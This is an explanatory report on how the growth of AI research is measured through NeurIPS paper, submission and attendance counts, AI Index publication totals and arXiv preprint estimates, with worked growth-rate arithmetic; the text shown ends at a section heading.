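# The growth of AI research since 1987: papers, patents and funding as measures of the field's momentum

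## What is counted, and how growth is measured

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, is the largest yearly conference on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. About 600 scientists attended its first meeting, in Denver in November 1987, according to Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, lists 90 papers for that meeting and 1,899 for 2020. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 5,290 accepted papers for 2025, and Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, give 7,896 for 2026.

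Commentators often cite such figures, together with totals of AI papers, patents and investment, as evidence of how fast AI is developing. The figures directly measure field momentum, which is how fast activity in a field is growing, as judged by its papers, patents, money and people. AI systems may or may not improve at the same pace. A twenty-one-fold rise in papers may well accompany rapid progress, but it could also come from a larger workforce or a change in publishing habits, and nobody can tell these apart from the rise alone.

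### From a result to a published paper

A count of papers depends on the stage at which they are counted, and some stages are much easier to reach than others. In AI the earliest stage is usually the preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review (assessment by other researchers). Most AI preprints go on arXiv, a free online repository. A researcher pointed out in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) that arXiv's stated mission is to share papers quickly and freely rather than to check their quality. Preprint counts therefore measure growth in what researchers choose to post.

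A paper becomes a submission when its authors send it to a conference. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes the procedure at NeurIPS. Authors remove their names and keep the main text to nine pages. Reviewers assess the paper, the authors reply, and area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers, recommend acceptance or rejection. If the paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version, and at least one of them must present it in person, or NeurIPS may revoke the paper's status as a publication.

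The count of publications excludes rejected papers, even those their authors make public. Authors may submit a rejected paper to another conference, although NeurIPS forbids them to have a paper under review at another archival venue at the same time. One manuscript can therefore count towards the submission totals of several conferences before it appears in any proceedings.

Once a paper is public, other researchers may cite it, and citations accumulate for years. If the result has commercial value, its owner may also apply for a patent. The patent office often takes several years to examine an application, so a patent granted today may reflect research from a much earlier stage of the field.

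Many sciences publish chiefly in journals, but AI relies on conferences and arXiv, in large part because they are faster. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines scheduled the start of review for 29 May and decisions for 24 September, less than four months later. Journals such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* accept papers on a rolling schedule outside that cycle. When NeurIPS (2026) invited journal authors to present at the conference, 88 journal papers joined the thousands in the main track. A preprint avoids even the four-month wait and gives its authors a public date-stamp to show that they had the idea first. NeurIPS treats preprints and published papers alike when it defines the earlier work that authors must take into account.

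The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, part of a yearly statistical survey of the field, covered journal articles, conference papers, patents, citations and preprints. Each is a legitimate series, but they are hard to combine into a total because the same result may appear first as a preprint, then in a conference's proceedings and later in a journal. Adding the series together would count such a result three times, while counting only journal articles would miss much of what AI researchers regard as their main literature.

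### Input, activity, output and progress

Numbers taken at different stages of publication measure different things. Input is what goes into research, mainly people and money. Activity is the work researchers do with these resources, and submissions are a convenient but rough measure of it. Output is what that work produces, such as accepted papers and granted patents. Progress is the change in what AI systems can do.

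The distinction is old in science policy research. In *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research*, Martin (1996) drew on evaluations of large British laboratories and separated scientific activity, production and progress. Martin's "activity" covers the use of staff, funds and equipment. For AI, it helps to separate input from activity, since a company can double its research budget without submitting more papers. US budget guidance similarly separates activity from output. *Performance Measures* gives the example of teaching as an activity and graduates as an output.

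Research activity and output can grow at different rates. At NeurIPS, submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, a factor of 2.3, while accepted papers rose by a factor of 2.8 because the acceptance rate (accepted papers divided by submissions) increased from 20% to 24.5%. At the 2020 rate, the 2025 conference would have published about 4,300 papers instead of 5,290. The submitted papers may have been better, or the committee may have been more generous, and the two totals are consistent with either explanation.

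Martin considered publication counts a reasonable measure of scientific production but a much poorer one of progress, because most papers add very little to knowledge and a few add a great deal. For example, the official fact sheet for the 2020 NeurIPS conference records 1,898 accepted papers, one fewer than the figure usually given (NeurIPS, 2020). That total includes *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and counts it the same as every other paper.

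The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951) that giving every paper equal weight does not harm an index of activity, provided that the mix of important and minor papers stays roughly constant over the period. That is a considerable assumption for a conference that has grown from 90 papers to several thousand. Martin adds that employers' publishing practices and the weight of publications in promotions and grants also affect how much researchers publish, and an analyst cannot assume that these influences are small or cancel out in large totals. If the pressure to publish has risen everywhere at once, a bigger sample will not correct for it.

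Counting citations is a way to give some papers more weight than others. Martin treats citations as a partial indicator of impact, meaning a paper's actual influence on surrounding research, as distinct from its quality or importance. A sound paper in an unpopular field may attract few citations, and a famous author may attract many for ordinary work. Citation counts are also hard to compare over time. In an analysis of citations to NeurIPS papers, Microsoft found that recent publications tend to cite more papers than older ones did, so the number of citations grows with the literature whether or not the average paper becomes more influential. Microsoft did not adjust its counts for age because it knew of no generally correct way to do so.

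### The arithmetic of growth

Analysts usually state growth as a yearly percentage or as a doubling time. Both follow from a single formula. If a count stands at N₁ in one year and at N₂ t years later, the continuous growth rate g is

g = ln(N₂/N₁) / t

where ln is the natural logarithm. The yearly percentage increase is exp(g) − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / g, with ln 2 equal to about 0.693.

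For NeurIPS from 1987 to 2020, N₂/N₁ is 1,899/90, or 21.1, whose natural logarithm is 3.05. Dividing by 33 years gives g = 0.092, or growth of 9.7% a year and a doubling time of 7.5 years. Because each year's growth builds on the growth of the years before, dividing the total increase of 2,010% by 33 gives an annual rate that is far too high, 61%.

The formula uses only the first and last counts. Two hypothetical conferences that each grow from 100 papers to 1,600 over thirty years therefore get the same result, even if their counts differ in the years between.

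| Year | Steady conference | Late-growing conference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 252 | 100 |
| 20 | 635 | 100 |
| 25 | 1,008 | 400 |
| 30 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Over the full thirty years, g is 0.092 for both, again a doubling every 7.5 years. This describes the steady conference fairly well in every decade. The late-growing conference never grew at that rate. Its output was flat for twenty years, then doubled every two and a half years, growing 32% a year. The error becomes serious when someone extrapolates. If each conference keeps to its latest pace for another ten years, the steady one will publish about 4,000 papers and the other 25,600.

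The example is fairly realistic, since NeurIPS published about 150 papers every year from 1995 to 2000. From 2020 to 2025, its count grew by 23% a year, a rate that doubles it in 3.4 years. Growth rates measured over very short periods can also mislead. According to the AI Index, the number of AI journal articles grew by 19.6% from 2018 to 2019 and by 34.5% from 2019 to 2020, so forecasts based on either year alone would have been very different.

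On a chart with an ordinary scale, even the steady conference seems to grow slowly and then quickly, because it adds 152 papers in its first ten years and 592 in its last five. A logarithmic scale is better for comparing growth rates. Equal distances up the axis represent equal multiplication, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Constant percentage growth therefore appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the rate is higher. The late-growing conference's line would be flat for twenty years and then rise three times as steeply as the steady conference's.

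A series can count the papers published each year or the running total of all papers so far. Running totals are smoother, which is why Price used them, but they can keep growing when yearly output does not. In year 20 the late-growing conference publishes 100 papers, the same number as the year before, yet its running total rises by 5%. The two kinds of series have the same growth rate only after a long period of steady exponential growth.

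### How fast science grows as a whole

A growth rate for AI means little without rates for other fields to compare it with. Price supplied the classic comparison in a 1951 paper that examined *Physics Abstracts*, a journal of summaries of new physics research, and the mathematical literature on determinants and matrices. The physics literature grew exponentially between the two world wars. The mathematical literature doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, then grew by a roughly constant number of papers a year. Price tentatively suggested that a field at the research front attracts new workers in proportion to the work already under way in it, and that recruitment stops once the front has moved elsewhere.

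On this reading, the number of papers mostly reflects the number of people in the field, so it is closer to a measure of input than of progress. Price also noticed that sudden advances by individual researchers hardly changed the curves. If the same is true in AI, a breakthrough would be hard to find in the paper counts even with hindsight.

In a later paper, *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) estimated that the scientific literature and workforce had both doubled every 10 to 15 years, growing 4.7% to 7.2% a year, for almost three centuries. He saw growth in the richest countries falling short of this trend from about 1950 and expected the pattern to virtually break down there within 30 to 45 years, but he allowed that developing countries might keep the world total on trend.

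The world total of publications has continued to grow. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four bibliographic databases (catalogues of publications), one reaching back to the seventeenth century, and fitted growth curves up to 2018. For all publications, a single exponential curve, with growth of 4.10% a year and a doubling every 17.3 years, fitted better than a single curve that levels off towards a ceiling. A chain of exponential segments fitted better still, with growth of 2.87% a year before industrialisation, 5.62% during most of the nineteenth century, 3.78% from 1881 to 1952 and 5.08% since then, doubling the total every 14 years. The post-war rate for the physical and technical sciences, which include computer science, was 5.51%.

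These estimates depend on the method used. An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz, which used one database and a shorter period, found 2.96%. Bornmann and colleagues also caution that more publications may not mean more usable knowledge. An older article on Price's work in The New York Review of Books lends this some support. It gave a doubling time of 10 to 15 years for science in general but 20 years for very good science. At those rates, very good science would grow eightfold over sixty years, while science in general would grow at least sixteenfold.

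Roughly 5% a year is still a workable baseline, and AI stands out only to the extent that its growth exceeds that rate. If NeurIPS had grown since 1987 at the post-war rate for all science, it would have published about 460 papers in 2020, or about 530 at the rate for the physical and technical sciences. It actually published 1,899, around four times as many. At the baseline rate, the conference would then have grown to about 2,430 papers in 2025, less than half of the 5,290 it accepted.

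The comparison somewhat overstates AI's relative growth. Bornmann and colleagues measured running totals, whereas the NeurIPS figures are yearly counts. More importantly, a conference starts from almost nothing in its first year, and Price had already warned of anomalies around the time a field begins. Part of the excess may also come from researchers moving to NeurIPS from other venues, which would enlarge the conference without adding to AI research.

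## Papers at NeurIPS and other conferences since 1987

NeurIPS began as a workshop on a computer model that John Hopfield published in 1982. The model showed that artificial neural networks, programs built from many simple connected units, were feasible. According to Fesenmaier, Yaser Abu-Mostafa of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) organised the workshop there, and 75 people came. In 1986 a larger meeting in Santa Barbara drew about 150 scientists. Abu-Mostafa and a Caltech colleague, Ed Posner, then organised the first full conference in Denver in 1987, where biologists and mathematicians joined computer scientists and engineers.

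Abu-Mostafa chaired the programme and selected papers strictly, because he thought the conference's success depended on the quality of its research. He nearly rejected a paper by a member of the organising team and allowed himself only a poster. The 1987 total of 90 papers therefore reflects his standards as well as the amount of research available, and every later total also depends on what a committee chose to accept.

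### The count by year

The table below uses Paper Copilot's figures up to 2020 and official figures for 2025. A dash in the submissions column means Paper Copilot lists no total for that year. The last column gives yearly growth in accepted papers since the row above.

| Year | Submissions | Accepted papers | Acceptance rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | – | 90 | – | – |
| 1995 | – | 152 | – | 6.8% |
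| 2000 | – | 152 | – | 0% |
| 2005 | 822 | 207 | 25.2% | 6.4% |
| 2013 | 1,420 | 360 | 25.4% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 4,856 | 1,009 | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 1,899 | 20.1% | 37.2% |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Paper Copilot took its early counts from the conference's online proceedings, and its recent counts are close to the official figures. For 2025 it lists 5,275 accepted papers, compared with 5,290 in the fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025). Its 95% acceptance rate for 2025 is too high. The data included only 251 rejected papers, because NeurIPS makes rejected papers public only if their authors agree.

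The number of papers accepted at NeurIPS grew by an average of 9.7% a year from 1987 to 2020, but growth was far from that average for most of the period. Between 1987 and 2013 the number rose from 90 to 360, or 5.5% a year, the same as the post-war rate that Bornmann and colleagues found for the physical and technical sciences. By this measure, NeurIPS outgrew those sciences only after 2013. From 2013 to 2020 the number of accepted papers grew by 27% a year, doubling about every three years, and growth then slowed to 23% a year.

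### A full programme or a quiet field

The number of papers published at NeurIPS was steadiest from 1995 to 2000, when the annual counts were 152, 152, 150, 151, 150 and 152. If about 150 papers had met a fixed standard in an average year, chance alone would typically have moved the count by about 12 in either direction (the square root of 150), but the counts differed by at most two. Most likely, the organisers had about 150 places and filled them.

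The limit seems to have started around 1995. Before then the number of papers varied more, rising from 101 to 143 in 1990, for example, and from 127 in 1992 to 158 in 1993. In 2001 it rose by 30% to 197, then stayed between 197 and 207 until 2005. The organisers appear to have expanded the programme and again kept its size constant.

Submission totals, which are available for most of this later plateau, kept rising. NeurIPS received 650 papers in 2001 and 822 in 2005, an increase of 26%, or about 6% a year, while the number it accepted rose by only 5%. The acceptance rate fell each year, from 30.3% to 25.2%. The number of accepted papers alone therefore understates the field's growth in this period.

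It is harder to tell whether the same was true in the 1990s, because Paper Copilot has no submission totals for that decade. Neural-network research may also have been quiet then. But a committee with 150 places and enough good papers to fill them would have accepted the same number each year whether the field was quiet or busy, so the flat number of accepted papers is poor evidence for either.

NeurIPS still runs parts of its programme this way. It held 20 tutorials in 2025. For 2026 it chose 19 from 62 proposals, according to its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). The drop from 20 to 19 does not show that interest in AI has stopped growing.

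### What changed after 2012

The usual explanation for the later acceleration is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A landmark was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the University of Toronto, described in a 2012 NeurIPS paper. It easily outperformed every other computer vision program of the time. Researchers at IBM later selected the 3,300 most influential AI papers of the past sixty years. IBM Research's *How to visualize modern AI research* reports that the shift from older machine learning methods to deep neural networks stood out, and that NeurIPS showed a similar trend.

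Submissions to NeurIPS barely changed from 2011 to 2013, at 1,400, 1,397 and 1,420. They rose by 18% in 2014 and 10% in 2015, although the number of accepted papers fell slightly in 2015, from 411 to 403. Submissions then rose much faster, by 32% in 2016 and by an average of 39% a year from 2015 to 2020, doubling roughly every two years.

A delay of three or four years is plausible because established researchers had to learn new methods and new doctoral students needed time to produce results. It also fits Price's idea that recruitment drives growth. Growth did eventually accelerate, but the 2013 figures showed no sign of a breakthrough the year before.

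Later advances and heavy investment by technology companies came in the same years as the surge, so the timing alone does not prove that AlexNet caused it. The totals do not show how much each factor contributed.

### How a committee arrives at its total

Authors determine the number of submissions, within the conference's rules. The NeurIPS 2026 call for papers set a deadline of 6 May and required authors to submit each paper to only one of several tracks, each with its own submission system. The organisers determine the acceptance rate, with more discretion than the word "accepted" suggests.

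In 2025 the main track had 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 papers, fewer than one per paper, although each paper needs several reviews. NeurIPS's programme chairs, who make the final decisions, acknowledged that recruiting on this scale makes reviewing less reliable. Many area chairs were new to the job, and some new topics had few experts. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private.

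The chairs therefore used more than a score cutoff to decide which papers to accept. When reviewers disagreed, the chairs looked for agreement between the area chair and the more senior chair. As a result, they accepted some papers that reviewers disliked and rejected others with high scores after an area chair had found a serious flaw. They also rejected 11 papers, regardless of the quality of the research, because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

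Committees seem to aim for a customary acceptance rate, written or not. Submissions grew fifteenfold between 2013 and 2025, yet the rate stayed between 20% and 26% every year. The chairs described the 2025 rate as in line with previous years and were optimistic that standards had held. A fixed standard of quality would produce such a steady rate only if the mix of strong and weak submissions barely changed while the field was transformed. A simpler explanation is that committees habitually accept roughly the best fifth or quarter. In that case, the number of accepted papers mostly follows the number of submissions and is weak evidence of how many good papers researchers are writing.

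Even modest changes in the rate can distort growth over a few years, as a comparison of the two series shows.

| Period | Submissions, growth per year | Accepted papers, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| 2005–2013 | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| 2013–2020 | 31.1% | 26.8% |
| 2020–2025 | 17.9% | 22.7% |

Growth in accepted papers slowed only a little after 2020, from 27% to 23% a year, while growth in submissions slowed much more, from 31% to 18%. The difference comes almost entirely from 2021, when submissions fell by 4%, from 9,467 to 9,122, but NeurIPS accepted 23% more papers because the acceptance rate rose from 20.1% to 25.6%. The rate then stayed close to that level. Venue space cannot explain the rise, since the 2020 and 2021 conferences both took place online.

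Submissions are the better guide to activity, but resubmitted papers inflate them, and NeurIPS alone rejected more than 16,000 papers in 2025. If authors resubmitted every rejected paper until a conference accepted it, with the same chance p each time, the average paper would need 1/p submissions, which is 3.3 at an acceptance rate of 30% and five at 20%. A fall from 30% to 20% across all conferences would therefore raise total submissions by half without anyone writing an extra paper. Real authors often give up sooner or publish elsewhere, so the true effect must be smaller. AI tools that make papers quicker to write may also explain some of the recent surge in submissions to NeurIPS and other conferences such as ICLR.

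### The dispute over space in 2025

When NeurIPS announced its decisions in September 2025, some authors suspected that it had rejected good papers for lack of room. Rejections of highly rated papers added to the anger. A forum post, *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (root, 2025), was subtitled "When Full Scores Still Mean Rejection".

The programme chairs replied that they had to consider the venue's limited space and had monitored it throughout. After they settled the borderline cases, however, the number of accepted papers was comfortably below the venue's capacity. They said space had a negligible effect compared with scientific merit.

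This answers the charge that the chairs cut papers at the end to fit the building. People who knew the hall's capacity may still have judged borderline papers more severely from the start. At the 2024 acceptance rate of 25.7%, the 2025 conference would have accepted about 5,550 papers, some 260 more than it did. Even if lack of room explained that whole difference, it would have reduced the count by only about 5%.

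Conferences can expand so far because most papers appear as posters in a large hall, while talks need slots in a timetable. In 2013 NeurIPS gave full talks, known as orals, to 20 of its 360 papers, or about one in 18. In 2024 it gave them to 61 of 4,035, or about one in 66. The number of talks has grown far more slowly than the number of papers, so it would be a poor measure of the field's growth.

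The number of rooms limits the number of workshops, which are smaller meetings on particular topics that follow the main programme. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals and said it wished it could have accepted many more. The acceptance rate ranged from 21.5% in Sydney to 25.4% in Paris, partly because the venues had different numbers of rooms. There were 63 workshops in 2025. The increase of more than 60% in one year is partly due to additional venues, so it does not measure growth in research.

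### What counts as a NeurIPS paper

Published totals for the same conference can differ by hundreds of papers. For NeurIPS 2024, Paper Copilot lists 4,035 accepted papers, all from the main track. IBM Research gives 4,543, which includes the separate track for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), and says this is 50 times the number in 1987. The main track alone is 45 times the 1987 number.

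Whether a count includes the datasets track matters more when measuring annual growth. Main-track papers rose by 31% from 2024 to 2025. The increase appears to be only 16% if the 2024 figure is IBM Research's total, which includes the datasets track, and the 2025 figure is the official main-track total. From 2023 to 2024, main-track papers rose by 25%, but the increase appears to be 41% if only the 2024 figure includes the datasets track.

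Microsoft's *NeurIPS Conference Analytics*, which covered the years from 1996, counted workshop papers as conference papers. Each workshop decides whether to invite papers and runs its own call for them, so such a count depends on the choices of dozens of groups of organisers. It also grows whenever NeurIPS adds workshops.

Even with a consistent definition, paper counts from different years are not fully comparable, because the subject matter of the main track has changed too. The 2025 chairs noted that people with backgrounds from statistical physics to psychology had joined the NeurIPS community. Work that would once have appeared at a physics or psychology meeting may now count as a NeurIPS paper, so part of the rise may come from the conference covering more fields.

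### NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2026

The fortieth conference, in December 2026, has its main site in Sydney and satellites in Atlanta and Paris, according to NeurIPS's *2026 Conference*. Sokolov and Kogan report 7,896 main-track papers, which is 49% more than in 2025. This is the largest year-to-year rise in Paper Copilot's series, which includes the height of the deep learning surge. The paper count comes from the company Nebius's analysis of data from OpenReview, the online system that NeurIPS uses for peer review, so it may differ slightly from an official count.

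Sokolov and Kogan count accepted papers but not submissions, so the cause of the rise is unclear. If the acceptance rate stayed at 24.5%, NeurIPS must have received about 32,000 papers, about 50% more than in 2025. If submissions did not grow, the committee must have accepted 37% of them, a far higher rate than in any year since 2001. The first case is probably much closer to the truth, since submissions had risen by 38% the year before. The extra sites may have contributed to the rise, but if space was unimportant in 2025, as the chairs maintained, adding more should have made little difference.

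Rules on who may submit can also affect paper counts. The NeurIPS 2026 handbook linked to a US government sanctions tool that covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. Researchers were alarmed, and NeurIPS apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its legal team and corrected the policy. A mistake like this could discourage submissions from whole institutions even if their research had not changed.

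NeurIPS is the largest of the three leading machine learning conferences. Sokolov and Kogan count 6,352 main-track papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and 5,355 at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Together the three published 19,603 papers in one year, more than ten times the NeurIPS total for 2020. Adding accepted papers is safer than adding submissions, because a paper accepted at one of these conferences should not appear at another.

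The ranking depends on how each conference organises its tracks. In one comparison, Sokolov and Kogan left out papers that introduce benchmarks. This removed 440 papers from ICLR's total and 11 from ICML's but none from that of NeurIPS, most likely because NeurIPS sends such work to its separate Evaluations and Datasets track. Without these papers, the lead of NeurIPS over ICLR in main-track papers grows from 2,541 to 2,981.

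### Attendance as a second measure

Attendance provides a check on the paper counts, because people can attend a conference without having a paper accepted. The NeurIPS fact sheet lists attendance for every year since 2010. The table below compares some of these figures with the number of accepted papers, and includes Sokolov and Kogan's approximate figure for 2026.

| Year | Location | Attendance | Attendees per accepted paper |
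|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Lake Tahoe | 1,994 | 5.5 |
| 2017 | Long Beach | 8,008 | 11.6 |
| 2019 | Vancouver | 13,000 | 9.1 |
| 2020 | Online | 22,823 | 12.0 |
| 2022 | New Orleans | 15,390 | 5.8 |
| 2025 | San Diego and Mexico City | 26,382 | 5.0 |
| 2026 | Sydney, Atlanta and Paris | about 35,000 | 4.4 |

Attendance showed the rise of deep learning earlier than submissions did. Between 2012 and 2015, attendance more than doubled, from 1,676 to 3,852, while submissions rose by only 32%. People apparently came to listen before they had results to submit. Attendance would have been the more useful early sign of a change in direction at that time, although one episode doesn't establish a rule.

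The pandemic then made attendance figures much harder to interpret. When the conference moved online in 2020, attendance rose by 76% in a year, since nobody had to pay for travel or obtain a visa. By 2022, when the conference was in person again in New Orleans, attendance had fallen by a third from that peak. The number of accepted papers rose by 41% between 2020 and 2022, even though attendance alone would have suggested a slump.

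Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) advises caution with attendance figures, because many conferences have used virtual or hybrid formats and online attendance is difficult to measure. Its own totals combine in-person and online attendance. It attributes a spike in attendance at ICML in 2021 to the same cause.

Comparing 2019 with 2025 avoids the worst of the distortion. Over those six years, attendance grew by about 12.5% a year and accepted papers by 24%. The 2025 attendance figure still includes 2,366 virtual registrations. The fact sheet also lists about 24,500 people in San Diego and 463 in Mexico City, which together with the virtual registrations add up to 27,329, nearly 950 more than the stated total.

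The falling ratio of attendees to papers suggests that the audience has changed. In 2017 almost twelve people attended for each accepted paper, so many of them must not have been presenting in the main track. By 2026 the ratio had fallen to about four. Each paper brings at least one presenting author and often co-authors, so presenters and their colleagues probably make up more of the crowd than before. This makes attendance a less independent check, because accepting more papers automatically brings in more people.

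Other conferences are much smaller. Stanford HAI puts total attendance at the major AI conferences it tracks at about 101,000 in 2025, with NeurIPS accounting for 26%. ICLR drew about 11,000 people and ICML 8,000. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which covers the whole field and had an earlier boom in the 1980s, drew 6,290. The total counts a researcher who went to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in the same year three times.

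## Counting all AI papers, and the share that is deep learning

Machine learning conferences publish only a small part of AI research. NeurIPS accepted 4,035 main-track papers in 2024, while Stanford HAI, the institute that publishes the AI Index, counted 257,890 AI publications that year. The larger count covers journals, conferences, preprints and books, so no single committee's decisions can change it much, but it depends on the software used to identify AI papers.

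### How the AI Index reaches its total

The count starts from OpenAlex, an open bibliographic database of more than 260 million research publications. It succeeded another catalogue, the Microsoft Academic Graph, according to the *OpenAlex Methodological note*, and it records authors, institutions, countries and citations. OpenAlex uses papers' titles, abstracts, journal names and citations to sort them into its own set of about 4,500 topics.

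Stanford HAI explains the remaining steps in an appendix. Its analysts take the English-language publications that OpenAlex files under computer science and run the CSO Classifier on them. The classifier compares each title and abstract with the Computer Science Ontology, a hierarchical list of about 15,000 research topics, including 2,369 AI topics.

The classifier first finds topics that the text names directly. It then looks for related topics using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. Finally, it removes matches that seem irrelevant and adds the broader topics that the remaining ones belong to.

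The total includes research that uses AI as well as research that develops it. Suppose an abstract describes a neural network that predicts traffic on a mobile phone network. The classifier would probably match it to neural networks, then add machine learning and AI as broader topics. The paper would then count as AI even if telecommunications engineers wrote it and used the neural network only as a convenient tool.

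The list of topics also changes. The version released in January 2025 added more than 150 AI topics. Analysts need such updates to recognise work on new subjects, but the updates add more papers to recent years than to early ones, so totals made with different versions are not strictly comparable.

To tell journal articles from conference papers, the analysts match the OpenAlex records to DBLP, a carefully maintained computer science bibliography. They date each publication by its most recent version, so a 2022 preprint that a journal published in 2024 counts toward 2024. As a result, the series lags somewhat behind the research.

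National totals count a paper once for each country represented among its authors, so a paper by two authors in the United States and one in China adds one to each country's total. Papers with missing author affiliations go under "Unknown". That group grew from 20.7% of papers for 2023 to 39.3% for 2024, which could by itself lower every country's share.

The method leaves out research in other languages and research that OpenAlex files outside computer science. The second omission is probably growing. *(Non)-neutrality of science and algorithms* (Lampo, Mancarella and Piga, 2020) found that the share of physics papers on arXiv mentioning machine learning, deep learning or neural networks rose about tenfold between 2008 and 2018. Stanford HAI counts AI papers in the natural sciences separately, through a keyword search of another database, Web of Science. Adding the two totals would be unwise,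 because they are based on different definitions of AI and may include some of the same papers.

### Growth from 2013 to 2024

The AI Index total rose from about 102,000 publications in 2013 to 257,890 in 2024. The growth formula gives

g = ln(257,890/102,000) / 11 = 0.084

which is 8.8% a year, or a doubling every 8.2 years. Over the same eleven years, the number of main-track papers at NeurIPS grew by 24.6% a year and doubled every 3.2 years. NeurIPS published 0.35% of all AI papers in 2013 and 1.6% in 2024. Anyone who used the conference to represent the whole field would greatly overestimate its growth.

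AI research's annual growth rate was still about three percentage points higher than the post-war rate Bornmann and colleagues reported for the physical and technical sciences, although their rate is for growth in cumulative totals.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that AI's share of computer science papers nearly doubled, from 21.6% in 2013 to 41.8% in 2023. Dividing the AI totals by these shares gives roughly 472,000 computer science papers in 2013 and 581,000 in 2023, an increase of only 2.1% a year. Computer science papers outside AI fell from about 370,000 to 339,000 over the same period.

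So AI accounts for more than all of the discipline's growth over that decade. Some of the new AI papers must have replaced other work, either because researchers moved into AI or because they began using neural networks on problems they already studied. Stanford HAI notes that many parts of computer science, from hardware to human-computer interaction, now contribute to AI. When a computer scientist switches to neural networks, their papers add to the AI total without adding to the total for computer science.

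AI's share of computer science papers had slipped to 40.9% by 2024. The number of AI papers grew by 19.7% in 2023 but by only 6.3% in 2024, when the rest of computer science appears to have grown faster. The average growth rate of 8.8% doesn't describe either year well, and one slow year after a very fast one is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

AI publications grew by a factor of 2.4 between 2013 and 2023, although an online summary of the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), says they "nearly tripled".

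### The same year in different editions

The 2025 edition of the AI Index gives a total of 242,740 AI papers for 2023, and the 2026 edition's growth rate for 2024 implies a 2023 total of about 242,600. These totals differ by at most about 0.1%. Records added late evidently changed the 2023 total very little, so they are probably not the main reason for the low growth in 2024.

This agreement does not test the classifier, because both editions used OpenAlex and the same version of the topic list. The larger change came with the 2025 edition. Until then, the AI Index relied on outside providers with different databases and classification methods. Stanford HAI describes the resulting differences as slight, but joining the old series to the new one would still be a mistake. The growth rates for journal articles in the 2021 edition, for example, belong to the old series.

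Method can greatly affect the count of AI papers, even when researchers search the same arXiv categories. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) and *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) both used four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, neural and evolutionary computing, and statistical machine learning. The first found just under 89,000 different papers up to August 2020, while the second reported 143,000 up to the end of that year.

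Four months of new papers cannot explain such a gap. Authors often list a paper in several categories, and Klinger and colleagues' total was 139,000 before they allowed for this overlap. Krenn and colleagues' figure is so close to that total that it may also include papers more than once.

Breakdowns of the AI Index total are less stable than the total itself. Conference papers made up 34.3% of AI publications for 2023 in the 2025 edition and 23.8% for 2024 in the 2026 edition. These shares imply that the number of conference papers fell from about 83,000 to 62,000 in a year when NeurIPS grew by 25%. Stanford HAI suggests the cause is a delay in assigning papers to venues, since many appear on arXiv before a conference publishes them. Academia's share fell from 84.9% to 68.1% between the same two editions, also too sudden a drop to reflect a real change in who does research.

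The 2026 edition also appears to contain an error. Its text says that journals published 62.8% of AI papers in 2024, but its chart shows 124,000 journal articles, about 48% of the total.

### Estimates from arXiv

Counts of preprints suggest much faster growth. In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) collected preprints from eight arXiv categories, including AI, computer vision, robotics and information retrieval. After removing duplicates, they had 117,509 preprints from 1993 to 2019, including 33,396 posted in 2019 alone, or nearly four an hour.

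Tang and colleagues concluded that the yearly number of AI papers on arXiv grew roughly tenfold every six years, which is 47% a year, or a doubling every 1.8 years. Krenn and colleagues found that the monthly number of papers in their four arXiv categories doubled about every 23 months, or 44% a year. The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it seems, because both counts come from arXiv and include many of the same papers.

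The rule of tenfold growth every six years also fits the later years much better than the whole period. Under that rule, the number of preprints would have grown almost 15,000-fold between 1994 and 2019. Tang and colleagues' data show about 148-fold growth in the rate of preprints over those years, or a doubling every 3.5 years. They also mention fewer than 30 preprints a year at the start, which would mean a doubling every 2.5 years or less. By either figure, growth over the full 25 years was slower than the rule implies.

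At the other extreme, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* that the output of AI publications doubled only every ten years over the long run, while computing resources doubled roughly every two years. The table compares these estimates with the figures for NeurIPS.

| Estimate | What it counts | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
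| Douglas and Verstyuk | AI publications over the long run | 7.2% | 10 years |
| Stanford HAI, 2013–2024 | English-language AI papers in computer science | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| NeurIPS, 2013–2024 | Accepted main-track papers | 24.6% | 3.2 years |
| Krenn and colleagues | Monthly papers in four arXiv categories | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Tang and colleagues | Yearly preprints in eight arXiv categories | 47% | 1.8 years |

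### Why preprints grew faster

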